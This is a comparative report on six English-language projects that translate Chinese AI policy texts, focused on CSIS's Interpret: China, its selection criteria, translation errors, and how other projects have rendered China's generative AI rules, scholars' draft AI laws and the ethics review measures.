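# CSIS Interpret: China compared with other English-language projects that translate Chinese writing on AI

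## The six projects and the Chinese documents they cover

Chinese ministries, standards bodies, think tanks and law professors publish a great deal about artificial intelligence, most of it only in Chinese. Six projects make some of this writing available in English. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, runs Interpret: China. DigiChina is based at Stanford University. China Law Translate is a website for Chinese legal texts. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, runs a translation series. ChinAI is a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reports in English on Chinese policy and research.

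The projects are needed because Chinese engineers follow American AI work in English, while far fewer people outside China can read what the Chinese write. TechNode's *China Tech Talk 76* (2019) credited this comparison to Andrew Ng, former chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Graham Webster, who edits DigiChina, described people in Washington insisting that Chinese technology policy is all secret, when much of it is public for anyone who knows the language. He was speaking before the 2020 US election, in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*. In *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy*, his 2018 announcement of a grant to DigiChina, Hwang wrote that international debate about Chinese AI policy often went on "in a vacuum".

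Summaries fill some of the gap, but less than they used to. Jeremy Daum, founder of China Law Translate, argued in China Law & Policy's *Do We Still Need to Translate China's Laws?* (2015) that Chinese law had grown too sophisticated for a short summary, and that a reader now has to study the text itself and then the related official interpretations and local rules.

Differences in translation can also make a document hard for an English reader to find. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online and AI services, proposed rules for AI that imitates a human personality. The legal directory Chambers calls these "Personified Interaction Services", while *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, uses "Humanised" in the title of the final version. Someone who searches for one title may well miss the other. The word *anquan*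 (安全) is a more lasting problem because it means both "safety" and "security". Morrison Foerster, another law firm, heads its entry on one document "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Security Governance" and a few lines later calls the same document the "AI Safety Governance Framework".

Machine translation now produces a readable English draft of almost any Chinese document, but the reader still has to find the documents that matter and determine whether each is a law, a proposal or one professor's opinion.

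### Which documents carry authority

In *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI arranges Chinese AI policy from hard measures (binding regulations) to soft ones (voluntary standards). This order reflects legal force, and ranking by political weight sometimes gives a different one, as the speeches below show.

China has no general AI law. The national legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but had published no official draft by August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026). Instead, other laws include provisions on AI. For example, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported that the revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI.

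Most of the working rules on AI are measures, which government departments, usually led by the CAC, issue. Ng lists three early sets, on recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and similar media) and generative AI. The CAC issued its rules on humanlike AI services on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. Many of these documents have "interim" or "trial" in the title, which means that the government regards the rules as provisional, but companies must still obey them.

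A draft for comment is not yet in force, but it shows what a regulator is considering. It can change substantially before it takes effect, so an English reader who has only the draft may describe duties that never became law. The CAC published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and the interim measures that July. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*, the regulators dropped two strict requirements in between, one that training data and generated content be truthful and accurate, and another that companies retrain a model within three months of reports that it produced banned content.

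National standards are mostly voluntary, so they usually rank below the measures and the drafts that lead to them. One exception is a standard on labelling AI-generated content, which has been mandatory since September 1, 2025, according to DLA Piper, and so binds companies, as no draft does. The main body that writes these standards is TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee that the CAC oversees. Its documents also vary in weight. In February 2024 it issued a technical document that advised AI providers to watch for deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons. The first draft of a national standard developed from that document, released in May, left out those long-term risks, as Ng noted. The final versions of China's first national standards on AI security also kept to current harms, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reported. A translation of the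 February document alone would overstate what China asks of its developers.

Leaders' speeches and Communist Party documents may be the best guide to what officials will do next, though they create no duties for companies. In July 2024 a plenum, one of the party's most important meetings, called for oversight systems to keep AI safe. Ng counts plenum documents among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks. Speeches abroad are a weaker signal. At Davos in 2025, for example, one of China's seven top officials warned against unrestrained competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

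A think-tank report's authority depends on who backs it. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry that also tests AI systems, so its findings carry more authority than an independent commentator's. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarised another state-affiliated report, which accepted that people could lose control of artificial general intelligence but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. The report is useful evidence of expert opinion near the government, but it is not government policy.

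Scholars' articles come last, along with the draft AI laws that legal academics write on their own initiative. These drafts are easy to mistake for legislation. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) has the title of a statute, and only its subtitle, "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", identifies it as a proposal. The translators took the Chinese text from a university institute's account on the messaging service WeChat. A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a large state-overseen think tank, had released its own model law in August 2023. Concordia AI thought that draft worth analysing for what it revealed about expert thinking, but noted that the academy was not generally seen as a key influence on AI policy.

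### The projects

**China Law Translate** is the oldest of the six. Daum started it in 2013, when several long criminal-procedure texts came out, because he and his colleagues kept translating the same laws separately. Volunteers do much of the work, and any reader can edit the site, but Daum told China Law & Policy in 2015 that only about 1 percent of visitors had ever opened the translation panel. He named no funder in that interview. The site focuses on public law and leaves business law largely to paid services. The Wire China reported in March 2025 that Daum was a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center and still a contributing editor of the site.

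**DigiChina** began in 2017 as an informal collaboration among specialists at several institutions, including Webster and the Leiden scholar Rogier Creemers. One of its first major translations was of China's national AI development plan, issued that July. The think tank New America hosted the project, and the Harvard and MIT initiative that Hwang wrote for gave it $250,000. In June 2019 it became a joint project with Stanford. According to DigiChina, it now belongs to Stanford alone, and the Ford Foundation is its main funder. By 2020 more than 40 people had contributed, from students to government analysts. DigiChina publishes translations, analysis, expert forums and guides to particular laws.

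**ChinAI** began in spring 2018. Ding, now an assistant professor at George Washington University, translates Chinese articles on AI and comments on them in a roughly weekly newsletter. Paying is optional, and everyone receives the same content. The newsletter passed 10,000 subscribers in 2022, despite a choice of topics that Ding, in the fourth-anniversary issue, called "unsexy".

**CSET** opened in 2019 within Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, and Helen Toner, who helped found it, is interim executive director. Translation is one part of a much larger research programme. Ben Murphy, who spent 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency, manages an in-house translation team, according to CSET's *Ben Murphy*, and the centre also hires outside translators. CSET usually publishes a complete English translation with a link to the Chinese original. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists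 Google.org and the donor Craig Falls at $1 million or more each, followed by Eric Schmidt and several foundations. The report lists no gift set aside for translation.

**Interpret: China** started in February 2022 under CSIS's Freeman Chair in China Studies. Jude Blanchette and Seth Jones co-directed it in its earlier years. In August 2026, its website listed a 23-member advisory board but no director. The project publishes translated speeches, articles and policy documents, along with commentaries that discuss several of them together. Its subjects include AI, Taiwan, food security and the Middle East.

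Funding for Interpret: China appears to have narrowed. Older text on the CSIS website credits the Ford Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York with supporting the launch, and a separate *Interpret* project page still had that wording in March 2026. By August 2026, CSIS named only Carnegie as the current supporter. Both statements can be true, since one is about the launch and the other about the present. Ford's grant most likely ran out, but CSIS has given no date or reason for a change.

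**Concordia AI** is a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. Brian Tse, its founder and chief executive, also sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*. Its English newsletter began in 2023. That October, under the name Concordia Consulting, it released a survey of about 160 pages, which *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023) introduced to readers abroad. It has since turned the survey into a series. Concordia says it takes no money from governments or political groups. Its staff write the newsletter and the reports, and they take part in some of the events they cover.

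How active the six projects remained in late 2026 is clear in only some cases. Concordia AI was certainly publishing, since its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, carried a new brief on October 29. The evidence for China Law Translate is indirect. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026), published on November 22, links to the site's English page for a law that took effect in mid-2026.

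ChinAI had reached issue 365 in July. At about the same time, ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest from CSET's data group, listed the latest confirmed CSET translations, which were of a draft policy on training data and a plan for AI in schools. DigiChina looks slower. In June 2026 the newest date at the top of its homepage was December 16, 2025, although Webster was still leading the project in March, according to Harvard Law School's *How US Internet Optimism Turned to AI Alarm with China* (2026). Interpret: China is the hardest to judge. In March 2026 the newest commentary on its CSIS page was from April 2024, but that page does not list the translations in the project's library, so the gap does not prove that translation had stopped. None of the six has announced that it is closing.

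### Three kinds of work

The projects do three kinds of translation. One puts a whole text into English so that a lawyer or researcher can cite it clause by clause. China Law Translate and CSET mainly do this. A complete translation can be slow to appear: CSET's English version of the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* is dated May 12, 2026, nine months after the industry ministry posted the draft for feedback.

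Interpret: China and DigiChina choose texts they think deserve attention and have specialists explain them. Interpret: China publishes its selection criteria, which include an author's standing and how widely others cite a document. DigiChina also translates many laws in full. The projects' choice of texts matters as much as the quality of the translation, since readers will tend to take the chosen authors as typical of Chinese opinion.

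Concordia AI mostly reports on new rules, speeches and papers. Its briefs describe each one, translate a phrase or a few sentences, and give the staff's view of what it means. Readers learn of events within weeks but see little of the original text. ChinAI falls between reporting and selection. Ding translates a feature article in some issues, and in others previews ten articles in a few lines each and lets readers vote on the next one to translate.

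| Project | Host | Funding | Main kind of document | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Law Translate | Website founded by Jeremy Daum of Yale | None stated | Laws and regulations | Translating whole texts |
| DigiChina | Stanford University | Mainly the Ford Foundation | Technology laws and policies | Choosing texts, with commentary |
| ChinAI | Jeffrey Ding | Voluntary subscriptions | Media and think-tank articles | Choosing articles, with short previews |
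| CSET | Georgetown University | General donors to the centre | Government plans and draft rules | Translating whole texts |
| Interpret: China | CSIS | Carnegie Corporation | Speeches, articles and policy documents | Choosing texts, with commentary |
| Concordia AI | Independent, in Beijing and Singapore | Funders not named; no government money | AI safety policy and research | Reporting, with translated passages |

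The six projects overlap in places. Concordia AI led the English translation of the 2023 model law that DigiChina published. According to DigiChina's list of contents, its 2019 collection included an article that Toner co-wrote and an interview with Ding. When two of the projects use the same English phrase for a Chinese term, it is worth checking whether the same translator chose it both times.

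## How Interpret: China chooses and presents Chinese writing

Interpret: China publishes its translations in the Library section of its website and its specialists' commentaries on separate Analysis pages. CSIS says the project covers strategic topics in US-China relations and China's rise, so AI is one subject among many.

A Library page opens with the title in both languages and a short English introduction. English and Chinese paragraphs then alternate, so anyone who reads both languages can check the translation. The page also offers both versions as PDFs, a citation and an address for reporting errors. Some entries are excerpts. For example, the editors took passages on technology, military reform, supply chains and several other subjects from an official set of questions and answers on the July 2024 party plenum.

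An Analysis page usually lists the newly translated documents, followed by a short essay from each specialist. On CSIS's older Analysis pages, four people wrote about one Chinese scholar's article on American deterrence, while Jude Blanchette, the former co-director, wrote alone about a notice from a small town in Shanxi province. DigiChina's expert forums are the most similar format.

The Library was still growing in 2026, when CSIS added a report of a meeting on disaster preparedness that Xi Jinping chaired on April 28.

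### The five selection criteria

CSIS says its team works with subject experts to choose documents, and it publishes five criteria for the choice.

Interpret: China's first criterion for choosing documents is the standing of the author and publisher. This favours people at ministries, party schools, state think tanks and leading universities, whose readers are more likely to include officials. The second criterion is how widely others cite a document, which also favours established authors and works against very recent documents, because citations take time to build up.

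A document can also qualify because it adds to the "spectrum of debate" on a topic. This criterion gives dissenting or little-known authors their best chance of selection, and it encourages the editors to translate several texts on one question. In 2026 they translated six articles from a Chinese seminar on the US military action against Venezuela. CSIS's summaries show that the articles differed in subject and emphasis. A Peking University professor doubted that Venezuela matters much to the oil market, and a professor at the military's National Defense University examined American tactics. But all six articles came from one journal, published by a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, so they cover only the part of the debate that the journal's editors were willing to print.

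A document can meet the fourth criterion by representing the "official line" or by making a new argument that might influence policy. Ordinary academic articles and technical reports, which are neither official nor surprising, are less likely to qualify.

Finally, the editors consider whether a document is meant to signal a position to audiences in China or abroad. This criterion favours leaders' speeches and reports of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body of about two dozen people. Such texts help diplomats understand what the Chinese government wants foreigners to hear, but they are weaker evidence of what officials say to each other in private.

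None of the criteria concerns legal force or technical content. CSIS does not say how it weighs the criteria or which one each text met. For Politburo meetings, the introduction explains their value as signals, but for many scholars' articles the reader has to guess whether the editors considered the view typical or unusual.

### What the Library holds on AI

In September 2025, CSIS's list of texts tagged "AI" had ten entries. Six were mainly about AI or algorithms:

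- an article on AI and the labour market
- an article on ChatGPT and national security
- a CAICT white paper on AI-generated content
- a report of a speech by Wu Zhaohui, then vice minister of science and technology
- an article on possible US-China talks about AI
- a CAC explanation of its rules on algorithms

The other four had wider subjects, such as the war in Ukraine or a State Council meeting that also discussed food delivery. That list did not include a report of a 2025 Politburo session on AI, which brings the number of AI texts to at least seven.

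Those seven texts are about 2 percent of the 335 that a 2026 study collected from the project. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the ten entries may be only the first page of results. AI is also a small part of other sections of the site. Of ten consecutive documents from 2025, three were on diplomacy with China's neighbours, two were on the economy and five were on Politburo sessions, only one of which was about AI. Of the four Analysis pages that CSIS had filed under Technology by October 2025, one was about AI.

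The Library has very little on AI safety, in the sense of keeping advanced systems from causing serious harm. The closest text is *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, CSIS's translation of a January 2024 article by Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University. They describe the open letters of 2023 that warned of a "loss of control risk". They see an element of science fiction in the idea that AI will wipe out humanity, but they still want both governments to respond to public concern. The topics they suggest include openness about military AI, ways to identify AI-generated video, and joint work against crime and terrorism. They note that both countries want humans to keep control of machines, but they propose no technical research on how to do that.

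CAICT tests AI systems, so it is a good place to look for Chinese work on AI safety. But in June 2026, CSIS's page for CAICT listed only one text, a white paper from September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The English version, CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) White Paper*, is an excerpt that begins at the third chapter, on commercial uses. CSIS's introduction presents the paper as focused on consumer applications such as online shopping and film. The preface to the Chinese original, CAICT's *人工智能生成内容（AIGC）白皮书* (2022), gives technology and governance as much prominence as applications, and mentions copyright disputes and false information. The title page also names a co-publisher that CSIS's introduction omits, the research institute of the online retailer JD.com, which is relevant because the paper is enthusiastic about AI in online shopping.

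### One article from Chinese source to commentary

The article on ChatGPT and national security went through every stage of the project's work. Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong published it in the *Journal of International Security Studies* on June 28, 2023. They argued that generative AI would expose state data, widen the gap between rich and poor countries, change warfare, make crime easier, put people out of work and help technologically strong countries manipulate opinion abroad. They wanted China to set up a national AI committee and to share its technology with developing countries, partly to break what they called America's "Technological Democratic Alliance". They also proposed official inspections of generative AI, with scores that would affect a developer's credit rating and tax treatment.

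The English version, CSIS's *A Reshaped World?*, follows the article from introduction to conclusion. The translators mostly render *anquan* as "security", which suits an article about national security, but switch to "safety standards" in passages on the duties of AI developers. Both choices are reasonable, but someone reading only the English would not know that "security" and "safety" translate the same Chinese word.

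The translation gets one phrase wrong. Huang and Yao want the new committee to end a situation of "nine dragons managing the water" (九龙治水), an idiom for several agencies sharing a job with nobody in overall charge. In the English version, the committee would "solve the issue of an overall governing force", which loses the complaint about too many regulators. A reader of Chinese can spot the error in seconds because the original paragraph is directly underneath.

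CSIS's introduction highlights AI's importance for setting standards, raising productivity and controlling information, but omits what the authors want China to do. It also describes both authors as scholars from Huaqiao University, whereas the Analysis page lists Huang at the Central University for Nationalities and Yao as a master's student at Huaqiao. Huang may have changed jobs, but readers judging the article's influence still need to know that Yao was a student.

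The commentary, *Chinese Assessments of AI*, followed on April 2, 2024, nine months after the article's Chinese publication. In it, Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, and Rogier Creemers, an early contributor to DigiChina, discussed the article together with the CAICT white paper, Wu's speech and the State Council meeting. Arcesati connected the article's pessimism about American power to US restrictions on chip exports. She also saw a hint of the role China might play in governing AI worldwide in the article's plans for developing countries. Creemers focused more on the authors' fear that AI could sway public opinion, a worry he traced back among China's leaders to at least 1989.

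These essays supply much of what the introduction leaves out, and the two specialists noticed different things. Creemers also wrote that the four documents together "sketch the parameters" of China's approach to new technologies, with control of risk as the first priority. He has read far more than these four texts and may well be right, but four documents that an editor chose cannot establish a national approach on their own, especially when they include an excerpt and an article co-written by a student.

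### The *Babel* study and its criticism

The most detailed criticism of the project comes from *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, a 2026 article in the translation journal *Babel*. It covers 335 Chinese texts and their English translations, dated between 1979 and 2025, and combines statistics on words and topics with close reading of passages in their historical setting.

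The study found few systematic differences of meaning between the Chinese and the English. It attributed the project's influence to "translation-as-curation", meaning the choice of texts and how the site presents them. Two frames recurred: geopolitical and security competition, and economic development. There were also bursts of attention to Taiwan and military tension. The language often conveyed grievance, urgency and efforts to manage threats. Much of that tone was already in the Chinese, as it is in Huang and Yao's complaints about Western media, but the study argues that an institution's framing can change how a faithful translation is read.

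CSIS promises a "more objective" understanding than readers would get by relying on other people's accounts. Blanchette made that point on the project's website, as reported by Moriyasu (2023) in *U.S. translation project opens window on China's ambitions, fears*. The study quotes the aim as "objective understanding", which makes it appear more ambitious than it is. A complete Chinese article with its translation gives the reader more to check than a summary does.

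The published criteria also answer part of the criticism. Interpret: China says it looks for official positions and signals on US-China strategy, so it will naturally collect many texts about rivalry, and this is not a hidden bias. But the Library is therefore a poor sample of Chinese writing in general, and the phrase "understanding of China" could lead a newcomer to expect a representative one.

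CSIS acknowledges that translation involves "subjective judgments" and asks readers for corrections and better wording, but corrections cannot make up for documents that the editors never chose. They could fix errors such as two in the Tsinghua article. The English calls the head of the company Stability AI "Alex Mostaque", although his first name is Emad and the Chinese gives only his surname. The English also says that China, the United States, the European Union, Australia "and 28 other countries and regions" signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, although 28 is the total in the Chinese.

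The Politburo session of April 2025 is a small test of the claim about framing. In CSIS's translation of *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi calls for more coordination "among all parties" and a globally recognised framework for governing AI. The introduction describes this as "striving to set global standards", which sounds more like a contest that China means to win. The page's key takeaways are more balanced, since they mention international cooperation and Xi's call for a system of risk warnings and emergency response.

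CSET translated the same report, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), and its introduction is at least as competitive in tone as CSIS's. It begins with the importance of China "achieving superiority in AI". CSIS translates Xi's goal as to "gain an advantage", while CSET translates it as to "win superiority". The Chinese text on CSIS's page includes a sentence in which Xi admits weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies, but CSET's translation does not. CSET does, however, put difficult Chinese terms in brackets and note that the Politburo had held only one earlier study session on AI, in 2018. One document is not enough to compare the two projects, but in this case Interpret: China was not alone in its competitive framing.

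The *Babel* study takes all its texts from Interpret: China, so it cannot show whether translations from CSET or DigiChina would follow the same pattern. It also does not compare the collection with everything that Chinese authors published in those years, so the large share of geopolitics could reflect the editors' interests, Chinese writers' interests, or both.

It also cannot show what readers conclude, because it examined only texts. The little evidence on readers is anecdotal, and some of it suggests that the texts did not leave them feeling threatened. In March 2023, CSIS asked a panel of defence experts to read 87 pages of translated Chinese commentary on American strategy. According to Moriyasu, the former Pentagon official Elbridge Colby was struck by the nuance of the papers, one of which recognised that many US military moves were defensive. Another panellist had expected ideas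 from the ancient strategist Sun Tzu but found arguments like those of the American game theorist Thomas Schelling. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist, joked that Xi certainly does not read such articles, but she thought they could help American officials notice when China had misunderstood them. CSIS had invited these specialists and Blanchette had picked the papers, so a student or journalist who finds a single text through a search engine may react differently.

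## Who translates China's AI rules and draft laws

Interpret: China's Library has very few of China's AI rules and draft laws. CSIS does not appear to have translated the 2023 rules on generative AI, the AI laws that Chinese scholars have proposed, or the 2026 rules on AI ethics reviews and humanlike AI services. This fits its selection criteria, which are based on influence and official signals rather than legal force. Most translations of such texts come from China Law Translate, DigiChina and CSET.

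### The generative AI rules of 2023

The CAC published its draft rules on April 11, 2023, and DigiChina's newsletter announced an English version the next day. Four people translated the draft, including Helen Toner of CSET and Rogier Creemers, and Graham Webster edited the translation. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) includes the full Chinese text below the English, with links to the source and an archived copy. Square brackets mark words the translators added, such as "[i.e., APIs]" after "programmable interfaces". They also consulted China Law Translate's version during editing, so the duplicated work gave the editor a second translation to check against.

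China Law Translate translated the final version into English on July 13, the same day the CAC posted it. A copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *Generative AI Interim Measures* shows two companion pieces, a chart comparing the final rules with the draft and an overview of the main changes. DigiChina did not announce a translation of the final text in its newsletter.

The regulators relaxed the draft's demands on accuracy and retraining and removed its fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for cases where no other law provided a penalty. The final rules also exempt companies and universities that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, while the draft made no exception for research.

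Where DigiChina's translation of the draft differs from China Law Translate's translation of the final version, the regulators may have changed the rule or the translators may have chosen different English, which makes the two hard to compare. Article 7, on training data, has examples of both.

| Subject | Huang and colleagues, April draft | China Law Translate, July final | Reason for the difference |
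|---|---|---|---|
| Source of models | Not mentioned | "Use data and foundational models that have lawful sources" | New requirement |
| Personal data used without consent | "other procedures conforming with the provisions of laws" | "other situations provided by laws" | Translation |
| Quality of data | "Be able to ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" | "increase the truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity of training data" | Weaker requirement; "veracity" and "truth" are the translators' choices |

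The change to data quality matters most, because companies now have only to take effective measures to improve their data. The difference over personal data looks just as large in English, but it comes from the translators. The draft's phrase, 其他情形, means "other circumstances". China's privacy law allows some uses of personal data without consent, for example to carry out a contract, and the translation "procedures" wrongly suggests that the company must complete a formal step. China Law Translate's "situations" is closer. Its comparison chart is therefore a safer guide to what changed than two translations by different people. Sun and Zeng published another comparison, *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, as a guest post on the blog of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

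### Copies and competing versions

At least two other organisations translated the final rules into English. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation around the world, published an unofficial translation. The legal publisher LexisNexis has one on its Chinese site, under the names of the Cyberspace Administration of China and the other ministries that issued the rules.

Translations of the first article differ on the phrase 规范应用. In Digital Policy Alert's version, the rules promote the "standardised application" of generative AI, while in China Law Translate's they promote its "regulated use". DigiChina had also chosen "standardized application" when it translated the draft. The Chinese phrase refers to using the technology in an orderly way and within the rules. "Regulated" is the better choice here because "standardised" could suggest technical standards. But China Law Translate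 calls the document "Provisions" in that article and "Measures" in the next, although the Chinese uses the same word in both.

Other sites reuse China Law Translate's text. The Australian National University's library has archived China Law Translate's translation of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies that CSET's data group runs, copied the same translation, so the versions on the three sites are not independent.

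Copying also preserves mistakes. In AGORA's copy of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), Article 4 lists content that incites subversion, separatism or terrorism but omits the instruction not to generate it. AGORA's own additions are even weaker. The entry dates the proposal to July 2024, a year after the rules came out, and its machine-generated summary still awaits an editor's review. AGORA does warn that its copy is unofficial and may omit translators' notes, and it links to the original page.

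China Law Translate's editing system should let readers correct slips like that. As Daum explained it to China Law & Policy in 2015, the software divides each document into single sentences. A reader can click on one, rewrite it and approve the change, and every later visitor sees the new wording. The site records each edit so that an editor can undo vandalism. Contributors who log in get credit for their changes, though Daum said most preferred to stay anonymous. Nobody has to finish a document, and untranslated sentences stay in Chinese.

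Daum said, when asked, that he didn't guarantee accuracy. He relied on readers to make corrections, although hardly any of them opened the translation panel. This still seemed to be a weakness years later. Article 1 of the translated generative AI rules began with a small error, "so as promote", which was still on the site in March 2026, more than two and a half years after publication. Public editing lets anyone correct a translation, but it doesn't mean that many people have checked it. The wording can also change after someone has cited it. When outsiders submitted a complete translation, Daum planned to keep a PDF of their submission next to the editable page.

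### The draft AI laws

Two sets of proposals for a general Chinese AI law have similar names, so English readers can easily confuse them. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote one, the Model Law, and has revised it several times. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and six co-authors wrote the other, which came out in March 2024. *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024) describes them as competing drafts. None of the proposals is law or an official draft law.

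The drafts also differ in substance. The first Model Law would create a National AI Office and a "negative list" of risky products, which nobody could develop or offer without a permit. The person in charge of a company applying for a permit would have to be a Chinese citizen. Zhang's draft would let developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment in many cases, if they named the source.

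CSET's Ben Murphy and Creemers contributed to Concordia AI's translation of the first Model Law, which DigiChina published in August 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) opens with a warning that DigiChina had not edited the translation for accuracy or house style.

That warning matters because the translators use "should" for many of the duties in the Model Law. Under Article 24, for example, a permit "should be obtained" before anyone develops a product on the negative list. An English reader could take this for a recommendation, although the next sentence prohibits working without a permit. The usual Chinese word for a legal duty is 应当, which DigiChina's translators rendered as "shall" in the generative AI rules. CSET also uses "shall" in Zhang's draft and prints the Chinese word beside it the first time.

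DigiChina contributed a forum, for which it invites specialists to write short signed comments on a document. In the introduction to *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (Webster and Zhou), Webster explains that a scholars' draft may have little influence on the final law. For example, academics wrote a proposal for a privacy law in 2005 at the request of a government office, but the effort stalled for years, and little of their text is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

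Five specialists then commented on the draft, and they did not all read it the same way. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, who had helped edit the translation, pointed to the articles on human control of AI and on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. He took them as a sign that Chinese and foreign experts were converging on the risks of advanced AI. Johanna Costigan, a writer, instead praised the draft because she thought it dealt with present problems and avoided the doomsday talk of American AI executives. The text supports both readings, since it covers discrimination and privacy as well as loss of control.

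Mingli Shi and Qiheng Chen raised more practical doubts. Shi explained that the National AI Office was meant to end the overlap among regulators known as the "nine dragons" problem, an idiom that Interpret: China's translators later got wrong. She doubted that a new office could do this unless it got real powers and the existing agencies lost some of theirs. Chen pointed out that the draft made no separate provision for open-source models, whose developers may be researchers who cannot afford to comply. A newcomer would not have learned either point from a full-text translation alone.

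The Model Law then changed quickly, with version 1.1 released on September 7, 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), a note from the American law firm Akin Gump. Ding's *Expert Draft AI Law Changelog* (2024), issue 262 of ChinAI, tracks the changes from version 1.0 through 1.1 to 2.0 and links to DigiChina's coverage. DigiChina translated version 1.0, so anyone who cites that translation as the academy's current view needs a list of changes like Ding's.

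The drafters have since done some of the translation themselves, issuing version 3.0 in several languages as *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*. It is the "second iteration" according to its description, but at least three numbered versions came before it, so citing the version number is safer.

CSET translated Zhang's draft in about seven weeks, from its release on March 16, 2024 to May 2. The cover page lists all seven authors with their employers, and one of them, Cheng Ying, is an engineer at CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. This gives the draft a link to government that its title does not reveal, but does not make it official. CSET's introduction makes the draft's status less clear by calling it "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law". AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) is clearer because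 it includes a notice that the document has not become law.

The translation is careful. Etcetera Language Group, an outside company, produced it, and Murphy edited it. The footnotes explain choices that readers would otherwise miss, including the two meanings of *anquan*. One covers 通用人工智能, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". CSET chose the second because Article 94 of the draft defines the term by breadth of uses rather than likeness to human thought. The first would make the draft seem to commit the Chinese state to building humanlike AI. Another note explains that "outside the PRC" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, which affects whom the law would cover. CSET also has a glossary of over 15,000 terms, which helps keep its wording consistent across documents.

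### The ethics review measures

In August 2025 the industry ministry and other bodies proposed that organisations put risky AI work through an ethics review. Ten government departments adopted the final version on March 20, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026), and the ministry announced it on April 3. CSET's translation of the draft came more than five weeks after the final text. CSET acknowledged this on the page and said it was translating the final version. That translation does not appear in its publications list up to mid-July.

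The other English sources for the final text were less careful. *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reported the release the same day but called the measures a "guideline", which sounds voluntary. On April 8 the blog b2fxxx (2026) posted the earliest English version with a clear date, a Google translation it described as "very clumsy", and asked readers for a better one.

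Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published a better translation in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026, exact date uncertain). The piece contains an essay on how the system works, followed by a full, unofficial translation of the final measures. The translation is readable and complete enough for most purposes, though the essay needs checking against it. According to the essay, every organisation developing AI must set up an ethics committee, but Article 12 of the translation lets organisations without one use an outside review centre.

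In May, someone who relied on CSET's new translation of the draft would have missed two changes in the final measures, which appear in the Geopolitechs text. The final measures make privacy one of six subjects that reviewers must examine, whereas the draft had no separate heading for it. They also forbid a review centre to carry out both the first review and the expert re-examination of the same project, so that centres don't approve their own work.

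Other differences are hard to interpret. In CSET's translation of the draft, a committee can approve a project, deny it or "review again after revision". In the Geopolitechs translation of the final text, "approval after modification" replaces the last of these options. The rule may have been relaxed, or the English may just be looser, and only the Chinese text can show which.

CSET probably took nine months because it had other documents to translate first, rather than because careful translation takes that long. The same company and editor finished Zhang's much longer draft in seven weeks, with the same kind of footnotes, and DigiChina's four translators needed about a day for the generative AI draft. CSET took even longer to translate the general rules on ethics in science, which cover AI along with fields such as medicine. The government published them in October 2023, and CSET's *(Trial)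 Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) is dated April 3.

A late CSET translation lets readers follow references between documents without knowing Chinese. The AI ethics draft refers constantly to those general rules, and CSET's footnotes link to its English versions of the rules, a 2022 policy on science ethics and the underlying law. The draft remains somewhat useful once the final text exists, because it shows what the ministries changed. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* (2026) presented it as background to the final measures. CSET (2023) also invites readers to request translations of particular documents through an online form and to send corrections to Murphy.

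### Humanlike AI services and other work in 2026

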